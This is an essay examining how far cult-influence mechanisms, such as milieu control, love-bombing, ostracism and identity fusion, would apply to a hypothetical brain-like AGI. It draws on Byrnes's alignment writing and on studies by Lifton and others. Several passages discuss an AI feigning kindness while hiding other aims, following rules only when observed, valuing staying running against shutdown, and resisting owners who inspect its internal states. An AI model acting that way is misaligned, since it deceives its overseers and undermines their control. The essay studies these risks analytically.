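# Limits of the cult analogy for artificial reasoners

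## What the analogy compares

A cult, or high-demand group, requires extensive commitment from its members and regulates what they believe, whom they see and how they behave. People who think about the future of artificial intelligence sometimes argue that if a sensible adult can become lastingly committed to a cult's doctrine, perhaps an artificial reasoner could too. The comparison is most interesting for brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and plan using the same main algorithms as the human brain. Judging the comparison requires knowing fairly precisely what cults do to people, which parts of a person they affect, and which of those parts the artificial system would have.

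### The word "cult"

"Cult" originally just meant worship. One reference work, quoted in Atla's *A Genealogy of a Subject Heading*, still defines it as collective veneration, but adds that Westerners usually mean a group that has departed from the normal religions and looks foreign or dangerous. Scholars of religion now mostly write "new religious movement". The essay *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* criticizes both terms, the older because it is inherently pejorative and the newer because people can misapply it to religions that are not new. In *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, Kent and Lindquist (2020) note that the choice of word tends to reveal the writer's sympathies, and they settle on "controversial religions". That term still leaves out political cults, in which two of the researchers they discuss, Janja Lalich and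 Alexandra Stein, spent years. The definition by commitment and regulation covers those groups too, without judging anyone's religion.

### Lifton's eight criteria

The usual list of what cults do to their members comes from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied people who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme of political re-education. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he drew eight criteria from their cases for judging any environment, religious or not. He ties most of them to an emotion, though several also affect how a person gathers or weighs evidence.

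| Criterion | What the group does | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Controls what members hear, read and say, and as far as possible what they tell themselves | The stream of evidence |
| Mystical manipulation | Stages experiences from above so that they seem spontaneous | Trust, and the member's guesses about causes |
| Demand for purity | Splits the world into pure and impure and sets a standard nobody can meet | Guilt, shame, fear of ostracism |
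| Cult of confession | Makes members expose their faults, real or invented | Guilt, self-image, the wish for closeness |
| Sacred science | Puts the doctrine beyond question and presents it as science | The rule for updating beliefs, the wish for certainty |
| Loading the language | Squeezes hard questions into stock phrases that end discussion | The concepts a member thinks with, the wish to belong |
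| Doctrine over person | Overrides experience and rewrites memory to fit the doctrine | The reading of evidence, self-image |
| Dispensing of existence | Recognises a right to exist only in those on the one true path | Fear of annihilation |

A mechanism is need-dependent if it works only on a target with a particular motive or bodily need. It is learner-general if it works through data or the updating of beliefs, because it could then in principle work on any learner, meaning any human or artificial system that changes its beliefs or dispositions in response to data. Milieu control is the clearest learner-general item on Lifton's list, and he treats it as the basis of all the others. The demand for purity is almost entirely need-dependent. Most of the rest are mixtures. Sacred science, for example, is a rule against updating, but Lifton describes it as enforced by the guilt and fear that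 members may feel when drawn to contrary ideas. Whether something other than emotion could enforce such a rule in a machine is a separate question.

In a later preface to the book, Lifton defined cults partly by these same patterns, together with a charismatic leader who becomes an object of worship and a tendency to manipulation from above. This definition assumes that cults use these mechanisms, which makes it harder to investigate whether they do and how well the mechanisms work. Lifton was more cautious in the 1961 chapter, writing that no milieu ever achieves complete totalism and that many fairly moderate ones show some signs of it.

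The psychologist Margaret Singer, who often testified as an expert witness against new religions in American courts, named six conditions for brainwashing, which the sociologist David Bromley sets out in *Brainwashing (Debate)* (2005). Her list and Lifton's both include control of information and a closed system of ideas. But Singer's first condition is keeping recruits unaware that any programme of change exists, while the officials Lifton described saw no need for secrecy. Neither list has a separate entry for hunger or violence, which act on the body and which the prison camps of the Korean War used freely.

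Scholars have argued for decades over whether any of this amounts to "brainwashing", partly because the term is vague. In a complaint that Kent and Lindquist reproduce, Bromley could not tell whether it meant a group's structure, the process inside it, its leaders' intent or the member's final state. Critics add that the theory requires the member to have lost free will, which no observation could confirm or refute. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who defends the concept, replies that free will has nothing to do with it. His *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) reduces the idea to one of several factors that make a group hard to leave. According to *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*, Bromley still thought Zablocki's formulation untestable and pointed to the groups' low recruitment and high turnover. Lawsuits have deepened the dispute, since scholars from both camps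 appear in them as expert witnesses. Still, the camps agree on a good deal. Bromley has "little doubt" that some group settings complicate members' autonomy and may compromise it. Eileen Barker, whose 1984 study of the Unification Church became a standard argument against brainwashing, later interviewed a convicted terrorist whom others had groomed as a suicide bomber, and concluded that social influences had controlled the woman's mind to an almost irresistible degree. Zablocki allows that the process may work on only a few people, and neither camp defends the idea of a technique that can overpower anyone at will.

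### Brain-like AGI and language models

The comparison involves a proposed machine that Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, classes as a yet-to-be-invented form of "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". Reinforcement learning is learning from reward and punishment. "Model-based" means the system also learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan. "Actor-critic" means one part proposes what to do while another learns to judge the proposals.

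Such a system begins with a nearly empty world model. It fills the model by predicting its next inputs and correcting itself when a prediction fails, which is how it learns that stoves burn and that people queue for ice cream. It also has a reward function, code in which the programmers specify what counts as good or bad for it. Byrnes places the human counterpart mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where pain counts as bad and eating when hungry as good. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* traces every human desire, including desires for compassion and justice, directly or indirectly to that source. A system doesn't get goals from learning alone. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a program that learned to play board and video games, which would make random moves forever if its reward were fixed at zero.

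The planner proposes a thought, which may be a plan, a memory or an idle notion, and the critic estimates its value from what similar thoughts have led to before. If the estimate is high, the thought persists and begins to steer action. Otherwise, another thought replaces it. A hungry person thinks of a particular restaurant, likes the thought and walks to the bus stop, although nothing in the hypothalamus concerns buses. Over time the planner learns to favour all sorts of thoughts, many of them only distantly related to any built-in reward.

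The brain's learning may not separate cleanly from its drives. In the third post of his series, Byrnes assigns more than 90 per cent of the brain to a part that learns from scratch and the rest to a "Steering Subsystem" of built-in reactions. He expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to disagree, since they think evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. If they are right, engineers who copied the cortex closely might also copy some social machinery.

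A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, gets its behaviour differently. Developers first train it to predict human text and then adjust it with further training. Byrnes stresses how odd it is that the model produces in a given context whatever it has learned to expect there. A person who watches Ahmed queue for ice cream, by contrast, learns something about Ahmed and about the queue, but joins the queue only if ice cream, or fitting in, already appeals to them. The same goes for a brain-like AGI, except that fitting in may not appeal to it at all.

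The difference is large for cults. Training a language model on a sect's sermons would by itself make the model more likely to preach. A brain-like AGI that read the sermons would learn that these people preach, but it would need some further reason, traceable to reward, before it preached. A language model that has also had a lot of reinforcement learning sits somewhere between the two designs. In 2025, Byrnes credited imitation with roughly 99 per cent of a language model's competence, based partly on a made-up example, and allowed that the figure might stop holding as developers scaled up reinforcement learning.

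### The argument and where it could fail

Set out as an argument, the analogy runs:

1. Cults and doctrines capture some people whose brains are ordinary.
2. A brain-like AGI would share the machinery through which this happens.
3. So a doctrine could capture a brain-like AGI.

The claim about people is the safer of the two premises. A few genuine cases would make it true however many recruits leave, although a low rate makes it a poorer guide to how likely capture is. The analogy depends mostly on the claim of shared machinery, which could mean shared learning and planning algorithms or shared drives. A brain-like AGI has the brain's learning and planning algorithms by definition, but Byrnes says explicitly that the term does not imply the brain's drives. On the 90 per cent estimate, an engineer could reproduce almost the whole brain and still leave out whatever makes guilt, shame and ostracism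 hurt. The demand for purity might have no effect on such a machine, even though it would be very brain-like.

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* makes a similar argument with a hopeful conclusion, that if humans can act in ways that lead to a good future, then probably "sufficiently human-like AGIs" can too. This argument depends on the word "sufficiently", just as the cult analogy depends on "share the machinery". Byrnes notes that people grow up in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, so the same drives may not produce the same conduct in an AGI. Byrnes also wouldn't copy every human drive. The proposal leaves out spite but keeps sympathy and Approval Reward, the supposed human drive that rewards the thought of being approved of by people one cares about. Such social drives, which are built-in rewards and punishments that depend on other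 minds, are therefore a design choice. Two brain-like AGIs with different reward functions could differ completely in their susceptibility to one cult practice but be equally susceptible to another.

That rules out a single answer for the whole analogy. Each mechanism needs its own test, made up of three questions:

- What does the mechanism act on?
- Does the artificial system have that thing?
- Could something else do the same work?

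Milieu control applies readily to artificial reasoners because it acts on the stream of evidence, which every learner has. The dispensing of existence is harder to carry over because it acts on the fear of annihilation, which programmers may never have written into the reward function. But a system that cares about how the world will look in a year has a practical reason to still be running then, so a threat of shutdown could affect it in some of the ways terror affects a person. Lacking a human weakness therefore doesn't prove that a system is safe, because something else may serve as a substitute. An AGI that feels no guilt can't be manipulated through guilt, but anyone with access to its reward signal could punish dissent directly.

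### False belief, conformity and value capture

The word "capture" is too coarse because it covers three different outcomes. A mechanism can leave its target with a false belief. It can produce outward conformity, in which the target acts as the group wants without sharing its views. It can also cause value capture, a lasting change in what the target pursues that comes from a doctrine or group rather than from reasons the target would earlier have accepted. Any of these can occur alone. A doctor with wrong information about a drug will withhold it out of the same concern for patients, and correcting the information fixes the problem. Lifton describes people who conform outwardly, repeating the expected clichés in public while searching for better words in private.

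Thought reform seems to have produced much more conformity than conversion. Bromley recounts that all forty of Lifton's subjects collaborated with their jailers, for instance by signing statements against the United States or confessing to germ warfare. Two still held those positions once they were out of the officials' reach, and Lifton found that both were drawn by temperament to total systems of belief. These two are cases of lock-in, in which a belief persists after the pressure that produced it is gone. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who studied prisoners of the Korean War, found compliance but no conversions. About a third of the surviving American prisoners collaborated. Of nearly 4,500 still in captivity at the end of the war, twenty-one refused to go home, and eleven of those later asked to return.

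These figures are skewed because Lifton's subjects had all moved to Hong Kong, which excluded converts who stayed in China. Prison camps are also a poor guide to groups that people join freely. Even so, an observer who took the signed confessions as proof of changed minds would have been wrong about most of the people who signed.

In a brain-like AGI, the three outcomes would occur in different parts of the system. False belief is an error in the world model. Conformity is a plan that the system follows only while it is useful. Byrnes expects that an AGI whose designers have not solved the reward problem would conform in this way, feigning kindness while hiding quite different aims. Value capture is a change in the critic, which then scores thoughts of serving the doctrine highly for their own sake. False data enters the world model directly and affects the critic only indirectly.

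The critic attaches its scores to concepts in the world model, and those concepts keep shifting as the system learns. In the *Notes*, Byrnes calls the resulting problem the "visceral reaction updating dilemma." If designers keep correcting the scores, the system will eventually meet situations in which their labels no longer match what they intended. If they stop, the concepts will keep shifting and the old scores will no longer mean what they did. Loaded language could therefore still influence an AGI indirectly. A doctrine that gradually changed what the system counted as "harm" or "honesty" would redirect its conduct without changing its reward function.

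Freezing an AGI's values would be a crude remedy. Byrnes points out that fixed values prevent moral growth and become brittle as technology and understanding change, but that if the values can change, we can't reason about what the AGI will want later. This is why the definition of value capture mentions reasons. Someone who gives up meat after hearing a good argument has changed their values without being captured. Cases are harder to judge when the doctrine has also taught its followers what counts as a good argument.

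## Belonging, fear of ostracism and love-bombing

Shame, guilt and the fear of ostracism recur throughout Lifton's list, and they hurt only because the person who feels them cares what other people think. A group that wants to use these feelings must first make a newcomer care about its opinion. Critics of cults call the usual method love-bombing, in which members give the newcomer far more attention and affection than strangers normally offer.

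The group gives a lonely recruit warmth that was missing elsewhere. As evenings and weekends go to the group, older friendships lapse, and the group becomes the recruit's main source of company. It can then influence the recruit by withdrawing that warmth. It may not have to do this often, because a member who has been treated coldly for a day, or has seen it happen to someone else, can guess that open disagreement would bring the same treatment.

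The standard description of the underlying motive comes from *The Need to Belong*, a 1995 review by the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary. They argued that people have a basic drive to form and keep at least a few lasting, caring relationships, and that people with enough close ties look for fewer new ones. They also argued that one relationship can partly replace another. If they are right, love-bombing should work best on people with few ties, and a group can partly replace family and friends.

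### Relief that depends on the group

In *A Charismatic Religious Sect: The Divine Light Mission*, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter (1989) describes going to a festival near Orlando, Florida, to survey the followers of a young Indian guru. A respected member had vouched for him, so people greeted him warmly and offered to help. Then an organiser asked whether the leadership had approved the survey, and the leadership refused permission. The same people became civil but distant, and Galanter felt like a non-person. Towards evening the same day, the leadership changed its mind, and the warmth returned at once.

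The episode illustrates how quickly and uniformly a close-knit group can give and withdraw affection. At any given time, the people Galanter met were either all warm to him or all cold. The coldness hurt, but he had a life and a profession elsewhere, and he reports no change in what he believed.

Galanter describes an eighteen-year-old follower he calls Janice. A married man had ended an affair with her two months earlier. She had become depressed, could no longer meditate properly, and felt she owed the guru extra work to make up for it. When a volunteer counsellor asked how she felt about the people she meditated with, Janice said they were like brothers and sisters. The counsellor told her that being with them confirmed her faith and would soon bring relief. Janice calmed down, and the next day she reported that the guru's "Knowledge" was in her again. The affair never came up. In Galanter's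 reading, distance from the group had made her misery worse and renewed closeness relieved it. The group's standards had also caused some of her misery, since a girl outside the movement would not have felt guilty about meditating badly.

Galanter had already named this pattern in *The "relief effect"* (1978). He reported that neurotic symptoms declined in people who joined a cohesive sect, and he suggested that humans evolved to feel better when they affiliate with others. His later surveys of the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called "Moonies", are broadly consistent with that. For *The "Moonies"* (1979), he and his colleagues gave 237 members a 216-item questionnaire. The members reported much more distress before conversion than after it, though their well-being was still below that of a comparison group of the same age and sex.

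*"Moonies" get married* followed up 305 engaged church members after three years. Eighty-five per cent had married a partner their religious leader had chosen, and 95 per cent were still active in the church. Close ties to the church seemed to offset the strain of these marriages, while members who did not meet its expectations were more distressed than the rest.

None of this establishes cause and effect. People often join a group at a low point in their lives, and many would have recovered somewhat anyway. The converts were recalling their earlier distress while belonging to a movement that taught them to see the past as worse. Distress could also lead people to break the rules, rather than rule-breaking causing the distress. Members filling in a questionnaire have reason to make the church look good, though if they did, it's odd that they still scored below average on well-being.

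In *Psychological induction into the large-group*, Galanter followed people through a 21-day series of introductory workshops. Those who eventually joined and those who dropped out late accepted the church's beliefs to the same degree and felt equally close to the group, but the joiners had weaker personal ties outside it. This fits Baumeister and Leary's idea that one relationship can substitute for another, and it suggests that people can accept a doctrine without committing themselves to those who teach it.

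People can also keep a group's beliefs after leaving it. Of the 66 former members Galanter studied for *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*, just over a third said they had serious emotional problems after leaving. The former members had reached a stable adjustment by the time of the study, an average of 3.8 years after they left, yet most kept a notable loyalty to the sect and its beliefs.

### Exclusion in the laboratory

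Although experimenters can't assign people to join a cult, they can study ostracism by leaving people out of a game. In 2000, the psychologist Kipling Williams and his colleagues introduced Cyberball, a computer game in which the participant tosses a ball with two or more other players. The participant believes that these players are people, but the program controls them. In the inclusion condition, everyone gets the ball equally often. In the ostracism condition, the participant gets it a couple of times at the start and then never again, without explanation.

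*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) pooled 120 of these experiments, with 11,869 participants. Most of the studies measured mood or four basic needs: belonging, self-esteem, control and a sense of meaningful existence. On the first measure after the game, ostracised players scored 1.36 standard deviations worse than included ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the average ostracised player was worse off than about nine in ten included players. On the last measure, taken about five minutes later on average, the gap was still 0.73 standard deviations.

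That is a very large effect for a few minutes of being ignored by strangers, and it appeared across countries, ages and both sexes. The drop from the first measure to the last is harder to interpret. First measures often cover how people felt during the game, while last measures may cover how they feel now or something else, such as a donation to charity. Hartgerink and colleagues also found that the time between game and measurement did not predict the size of the effect, which makes recovery a less convincing explanation for the drop.

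Williams's theory divides the response to ostracism into an immediate reflex, a period of coping, and a final stage of resignation, in which months or years of exclusion leave a person helpless, alienated and depressed. Researchers can test only the first two stages in experiments, because ostracising volunteers for a year would be unethical. The resignation stage most resembles what happens to someone whose whole community shuns them. Cyberball therefore provides good evidence that the drive to belong exists and reacts fast, but little evidence of how prolonged shunning by loved ones affects a person's convictions.

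Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018) looked at convictions in an experiment reported in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*. They surveyed 535 young Moroccan men in and around Barcelona. About half of them (267) said they would take part in or assist violence for causes that jihadist groups promote, and 38 of these agreed to a brain scan.

For each man, the researchers picked six "sacred" values, which he refused to trade for material benefits such as a better economy for his community, and six nonsacred values, which he would trade. The values included strict sharia in all Muslim countries and a ban on caricatures of Muhammad. The men rated how willing they were to fight and die for each value on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.69 for sacred values and 3.33 for nonsacred ones. Then they played Cyberball for about two minutes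 with players who had Spanish names and faces. Nineteen men got the ball only twice in thirty throws, and the other nineteen got a fair share. Afterwards, all the men rated the values again inside the scanner.

Exclusion made the men more willing to fight for their nonsacred values (p = 0.019 for the difference between the groups), while their ratings of sacred values barely changed. Brain scans showed a similar pattern. Across the whole group, sacred values produced more activity than nonsacred ones in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region earlier work had linked to retrieving rules. This difference was smaller in the excluded men because nonsacred values produced more activity there too.

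Pretus and colleagues take this as a partial "sacralization effect". But they also tested it more directly by offering the men the same trades a second time. This time, the excluded men refused to trade an average of 1.54 of their six nonsacred values, compared with 1.25 for the included men, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.597). With data from only 27 men, the test could have missed a real effect. Still, the study found a clear change only in what the men said they would do for a value, not in whether they would trade it.

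The people who excluded others in this experiment were also outsiders. The result is therefore less relevant to a cult that shuns its own members than to an earlier stage, when rejection elsewhere makes a person more eager to defend a group that will accept them.

### Approval Reward

Whether any of this could happen to a brain-like AGI depends on its having a drive that makes exclusion unpleasant. Steven Byrnes hypothesizes that the human version comes from a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Social drives 1* (2025) sorts the circuit's output by whether we regard another person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about us. We feel good when a friend is happy and bad when a friend suffers, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. Approval Reward is the special case in which the friend's feelings accompany thoughts about us. These responses reverse for enemies,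 so their suffering is pleasant and provoking them is attractive.

Approval Reward is strongest when two people are face to face and paying attention to each other. If someone likes Zoe and she seems pleased while they talk, that person gets a small reward and comes to want her good opinion. The drive also works when Zoe is absent. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes estimates that it fires thousands of times a day in most people, often when they merely imagine what a friend or idol would think. He argues that this imagined audience is why people take pride in following a norm when nobody is there to enforce it.

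Byrnes uses the example of spiders to explain why an ordinary learning system would soon stop responding to an imagined audience. The genome can build a detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for one that a person merely has reason to think is nearby. If the brain only punished the sight of a spider, people would soon learn to close their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the detector itself learns by association, so that thinking about a hidden spider sets off a real punishment signal. The same mechanism lets the thought of an absent friend's disapproval keep hurting.

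The reward functions that AI researchers normally write have nothing like this. Byrnes calls them "behaviorist", meaning roughly that they score what a system does and what happens around it, but not what it is thinking. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn something closer to a desire to be noticed following them than to the pride in following them that one might hope for. That would leave the robot free to break the rules when unobserved.

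He distinguishes three kinds of future AI:

- **Language models** show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people, because they learned from human text. Whether this is stable is a matter of dispute, and Byrnes takes no side, since he did not expect language models to become AGI. How they come to behave this way is a subject of its own.
- **Reinforcement-learning agents**, including brain-like AGI, will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function. Nobody yet knows how to do that, and the human version isn't fully understood either.
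- **Utility maximisers**, the idealised agents of decision theory, rank outcomes by a fixed standard and choose whatever scores highest. Byrnes doubts that Approval Reward fits into that framework at all, at least in a form that would have its human effects.

A reinforcement-learning agent with a standard reward function should therefore lack the drive that love-bombing exploits. This assumes that Byrnes's account of that drive in humans is right, but several readers of his essay thought it was wrong.

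One reader objected that Byrnes stretches the concept of approval too far. He uses it to explain why people save up for a car, since he thinks the saver feels proud now, while imagining the plan or describing it to friends. If approval can explain that, the reader argued, it can explain nearly anything, and it's unclear what the theory predicts that a rival would not. The objection is fair for long-term planning, but it matters less for exclusion, where Cyberball experiments show directly that people react to being left out.

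Another reader pointed out that people get attached to particular people and places, and want others to know them, not just approve of them. Byrnes partly agrees, since *Social drives 1* lists loneliness, love and a general drive to think about other people as probably separate circuits. If so, the need to belong involves more than Approval Reward. An AGI with only Approval Reward might enjoy a group's praise without missing its company, and love-bombing would influence it less than it would a lonely teenager.

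A more fundamental objection is that social understanding and social feeling may be inseparable. Humans, the only general intelligence we know, are mostly sociable, so perhaps anything clever enough to read people well will also care about them. Byrnes replies that about one per cent of people are more or less sociopathic, and that everyone else can understand enemies well without caring about them. Jailers, for example, lock the doors because they know that prisoners want to get out. This is good evidence that social understanding can exist without social feeling, though it comes entirely from human brains.

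### How much approval has to count

A small invented example makes the dependence on design easier to see. Suppose a planner has to choose between staying in a group and leaving it. It scores each option as

score = task value + *w* × approval

where task value measures how well the option serves the planner's other goals, and *w* is the weight that its reward function gives to approval. Staying is poor for the task (2) but earns a lot of approval (+5). Leaving is good for the task (6) but earns disapproval (−3).

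| *w* | Staying: 2 + 5*w* | Leaving: 6 − 3*w* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | Leaves |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Indifferent |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | Stays |

The switch comes where the two scores are equal. Setting 2 + 5*w* equal to 6 − 3*w* gives 8*w* = 4, so *w* = 0.5. In general, the switching point is how much more task value leaving offers (here 4) divided by how much more approval staying offers (here 8). A group can't easily change how much a person cares about approval, but it can widen the approval gap, and then even someone who cares only moderately will stay.

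For a recruit with *w* = 0.7, leaving scores 6 and staying scores 2 before anyone in the group has shown any warmth, because approval plays no part yet. Love-bombing adds 5 points of approval, weighted by *w*, which raises the score for staying to 5.5. The recruit would still leave, but only just. If the group then makes it known that it shuns people who leave, the score for leaving falls to 3.9 and the recruit stays. In this case, neither the affection nor the threat would have been enough alone.

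If friends outside the group would be glad to have the recruit back, and their approval is worth 4 points, the approval attached to leaving rises from −3 to +1. Leaving then scores 6.7, again higher than staying. This may help explain why the people who joined the Unification Church in Galanter's workshop study had weaker outside ties than late dropouts who believed the same things.

Real planners are unlikely to keep task and approval so separate. The example also assumes that all approval counts equally, but people care far more about the opinions of friends and idols than about those of strangers. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that programmers could choose whose approval an AGI cares about, for instance with software that recognises particular people on video. A stranger's flattery would then have no effect, but the chosen people would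 have a great deal of influence, as would anyone who could impersonate them.

### Conforming for gain

Setting *w* = 0 in an AI system removes the pain of exclusion and the pleasure of being welcomed, but the system still faces the practical consequences of being shut out.

Suppose the planner is a research agent that runs on the group's computers. If it leaves, it loses access to them, which lowers its task value by 5 points. Leaving then scores 1 and staying scores 2, so the agent stays. Approval still counts for nothing, so the pressure to stay now comes from the task term instead of the approval term. Any loss greater than 4 points would have the same effect, whether the agent lost computers, a stream of data that only the group can provide, or allies whose help it needs.

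This behaviour can be called strategic conformity, because the agent goes along with a group to serve its other goals. One reader of Byrnes's essay argued that strategic conformity might grow into something like Approval Reward. Nobody can foresee every way other people will matter, so doing what the community approves of is a sensible default. For example, a customer who tips in a restaurant they will never visit again may one day need that waiter's help.

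Byrnes accepts that smart agents will adopt such rules of thumb, but thinks they will also learn when to drop them. He usually wears boots in the snow, but because he knows what they are for, he sometimes leaves them at home and does better than if he always wore them. Similarly, an agent that understands why fitting in is useful will stop when it is no longer useful. He thinks people's desire for approval, by contrast, is innate. It appears early in life and varies in strength from person to person, and people still care about admiration even when they know nothing depends on it.

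Byrnes argues that humans evolved a drive to avoid being disliked, even though planning can do the same job, because people are not very good planners. People who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries, even when they know what the injuries will lead to. Someone who did not mind being disliked might be just as careless about losing allies. The drive keeps people conforming when there is no longer any point, but it protects them from their own lack of foresight.

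By the same reasoning, agents without social drives may not be immune to the threat of exclusion, and may become more susceptible to it as they become more competent, at least until they can secure their own resources. An agent with *w* = 0 and poor foresight might leave the group without noticing that its computing power depended on staying. A better planner would foresee the loss and conform.

Much also depends on who controls those resources. An agent that can rent computing power from several suppliers can switch between them far faster than a lonely recruit can replace a circle of friends. But many AI systems run entirely at the discretion of a single owner, who has more control over what they need to keep thinking than any human group has ever had over its members.

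Setting *w* to zero also leaves Sympathy Reward unchanged. *Social drives 1* notes that if one person cares about another's well-being, the second can manipulate the first with real or pretended feelings. An AGI with sympathy but no interest in approval would not mind if the members despised it for leaving, but it might still stay if they convinced it that its departure would hurt them deeply.

### Why conduct changes more easily than belief

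Strategic reasons to conform change an agent's behaviour far more readily than its beliefs. A threat to cut off computing power changes what the agent gains by acting in a certain way, but it isn't evidence about whether the doctrine is true. In a brain-like AGI, the threat corrects only the world model's predictions about the group, specifically that the group punishes dissent. The agent can learn this thoroughly without believing the doctrine any more than it did before. Accurate beliefs are even useful to it, since it has to judge what the group will tolerate and notice when conforming no longer benefits it.

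If a second supplier appears and the loss from leaving falls from 5 points to 1, leaving scores 5 and staying scores 2, so the agent leaves. A human member with *w* = 1 facing the same change would stay, because staying scores 7 and leaving scores 2. The agent is not locked in, because only the pressure was keeping it there.

The human drive for approval also affects private thought, because thoughts alone can trigger it. A cult member who privately doubts the doctrine may imagine the leader's disappointment, feel a little of it, and then feel relief on dropping the doubt. Byrnes thinks that people readily find reasons for whatever feels better to think, so the drive can influence beliefs as well as behaviour. Much depends on whom the member imagines. One reader of his essay reported deliberately replacing the imagined judge with an invented character, and then starting to feel pride in selfish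 acts, which had almost never happened before. This is one person's account of their own mind, but a cult might gradually replace its members' imagined judge in a similar way.

An AGI with a human-like Approval Reward would be open to the same influence. If its approval term responded only to visible reactions, like that of the robot with the secret button, it would have reason to act devout but no direct reason to become devout. Byrnes worries about this even in systems designed to care about approval. In the *Notes*, he argues that "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty, because how one comes across predicts the other person's immediate reaction. He also wonders whether people behave well partly because they usually stand some chance of getting caught. He tentatively concludes that some motives, particularly those tied to pride, could survive without that chance, but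 that they don't arise automatically.

An agent that conforms for gain could still have its values changed. If serving the group reliably brings computing power, and computing power reliably brings success, the critic may begin to score serving the group as good in itself, which would be a mild form of value capture. According to *Social drives 1*, though, a learned desire lasts only while it predicts reward. This one could therefore last as long as the agent depends on the group, but should fade after that.

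The more serious exception arises when the group can inspect the agent's internal states. A cult leader can only guess what a member privately thinks, but an AI system's owners may be able to check. If they withdrew resources whenever they found signs of doubt, acting convinced would no longer be enough, and the agent would have a practical reason to become convinced. It would also have a reason to resist, since after converting it would probably do less to advance its present goals.

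## Identity, sacrifice and exhaustion

A member who stays for companionship can in principle find it elsewhere. Leaving is harder once membership has come to define who the person is. Two theories in social psychology try to explain how this happens.

### Uncertainty and fusion

In *Uncertainty, Group Identification and Intergroup Behavior*, Hogg (2024) explains uncertainty-identity theory, which starts from the idea that people dislike being unsure who they are and how they should behave. Joining a group helps because the group's identity prescribes what to think, feel and do. The other members then confirm this identity by agreeing with the newcomer's views and mostly behaving as expected. Hogg calls a group "entitative" if it has sharp boundaries, a clear structure and a shared fate. He predicts that people who feel unsure of themselves will prefer such groups to loose ones because they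 reduce uncertainty better.

In *Uncertainty, entitativity, and group identification*, Hogg, Sherman and colleagues (2007) tested whether people who feel uncertain about themselves identify more strongly with tight-knit groups. In the first study, they made 114 people feel more or less uncertain about themselves and asked how tight-knit they thought their political party was. In the second, they put 89 people into improvised groups and this time controlled how tight-knit each group seemed. In both studies, people identified most strongly with their group when they felt uncertain and the group seemed tight-knit. The second study is better evidence of cause and effect, but its groups were very unlike a commune because their members never interacted.

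The wider evidence is mixed. *Self-uncertainty and group identification*, a meta-analysis of 35 studies with 4,657 participants, found that the relationship between uncertainty and identification varied a lot with what researchers meant by uncertainty. Hogg cites it as confirmation, but its strongest correlation was negative (r = −0.26) and came from studies in which people who were unsure about the social identity itself identified with the group less. Doubts about oneself may therefore draw a person to a group, while doubts about what the group is may drive them away. If so, a cult has good reason to keep its doctrine simple and get rid of dissenters.

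Hogg expects the dangerous cases to arise when self-uncertainty is extreme and lasting, when people feel unable to resolve it, and when they have few other identities to fall back on. He also says no study has directly tested how self-uncertainty and a lack of resources combine to shape behaviour. Applying this to cults is plausible, but most of the experiments concern milder kinds of belonging.

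William Swann's theory of identity fusion deals with people who are already deeply committed to a group. Most people distinguish themselves from their group. Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2010) classify people as "fused" if, from a set of pictures, they choose the one in which the self lies completely inside the group. In *Dying and Killing for One's Group*, they gave Spaniards versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway trolley that will kill several people unless someone intervenes. Fused Spaniards endorsed jumping to their deaths in front of the trolley to save other Spaniards or Europeans, but not Americans.

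In the last study's scenario, a fellow Spaniard was about to jump to his death and set off events that would kill several terrorists. Fused participants endorsed pushing him aside and jumping in his place.

These findings come from answers to hypothetical questions, and researchers cannot randomly assign participants to be fused with Spain. Varmann et al. (2023) cite a review in which fusion predicted radical intentions better than any of dozens of other variables, but that result concerns intentions, not acts. Researchers have since extended the idea beyond groups. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* defines fusion as a feeling of unity with a group, person, value or abstraction, so a person could be fused with a doctrine that has no community around it.

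An artificial agent would need a lasting model of itself for either theory to apply. A brain-like AGI would probably acquire one through ordinary learning, since a system that makes long plans has to predict its own later behaviour. But a self-model doesn't motivate an agent unless something also rewards the agent for acting in line with it. A chess program, for example, could contain a perfect record of the openings it plays most often without having any motivation to remain the kind of program that plays them.

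Hogg's theory also requires self-uncertainty to be unpleasant. Any agent with goals has a practical reason to reduce uncertainty, but only by finding correct answers, because false certainty about its own abilities would undermine its plans. It might still value a tight-knit group for being predictable, which would give it a reason to deal with the group but not to identify with it.

Fusion is harder to recognise in a machine than in a person. Willingness to die for a group is striking in humans because they normally fear death. An AGI with no such fear, whose goal was to save as many Spaniards as possible, would jump in front of the trolley whenever that saved more of them, even if no group had captured it. The last trolley study would be a better test, because an agent that cared only about the outcome would have no reason to push aside someone who was already going to jump. If an AGI insisted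 on jumping in that person's place, that would suggest it had come to value its own role.

### Pride and the self-image

Byrnes thinks that in humans the reward for living up to a self-image comes largely from Approval Reward and its imagined audience, which also shapes what people regard as their real desires. Suppose someone enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire the outdoors, they will probably regard the walks as what they really want and the reading as a bad habit. If their friends are bookish, they will probably do the reverse, even though they enjoy both activities as much as before.

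According to Byrnes, this sorting also affects what people use their willpower for and how they would change themselves if they could. A cult that replaces a member's friends and idols could therefore turn the member's willpower against their old interests. To the member, this might feel like self-improvement.

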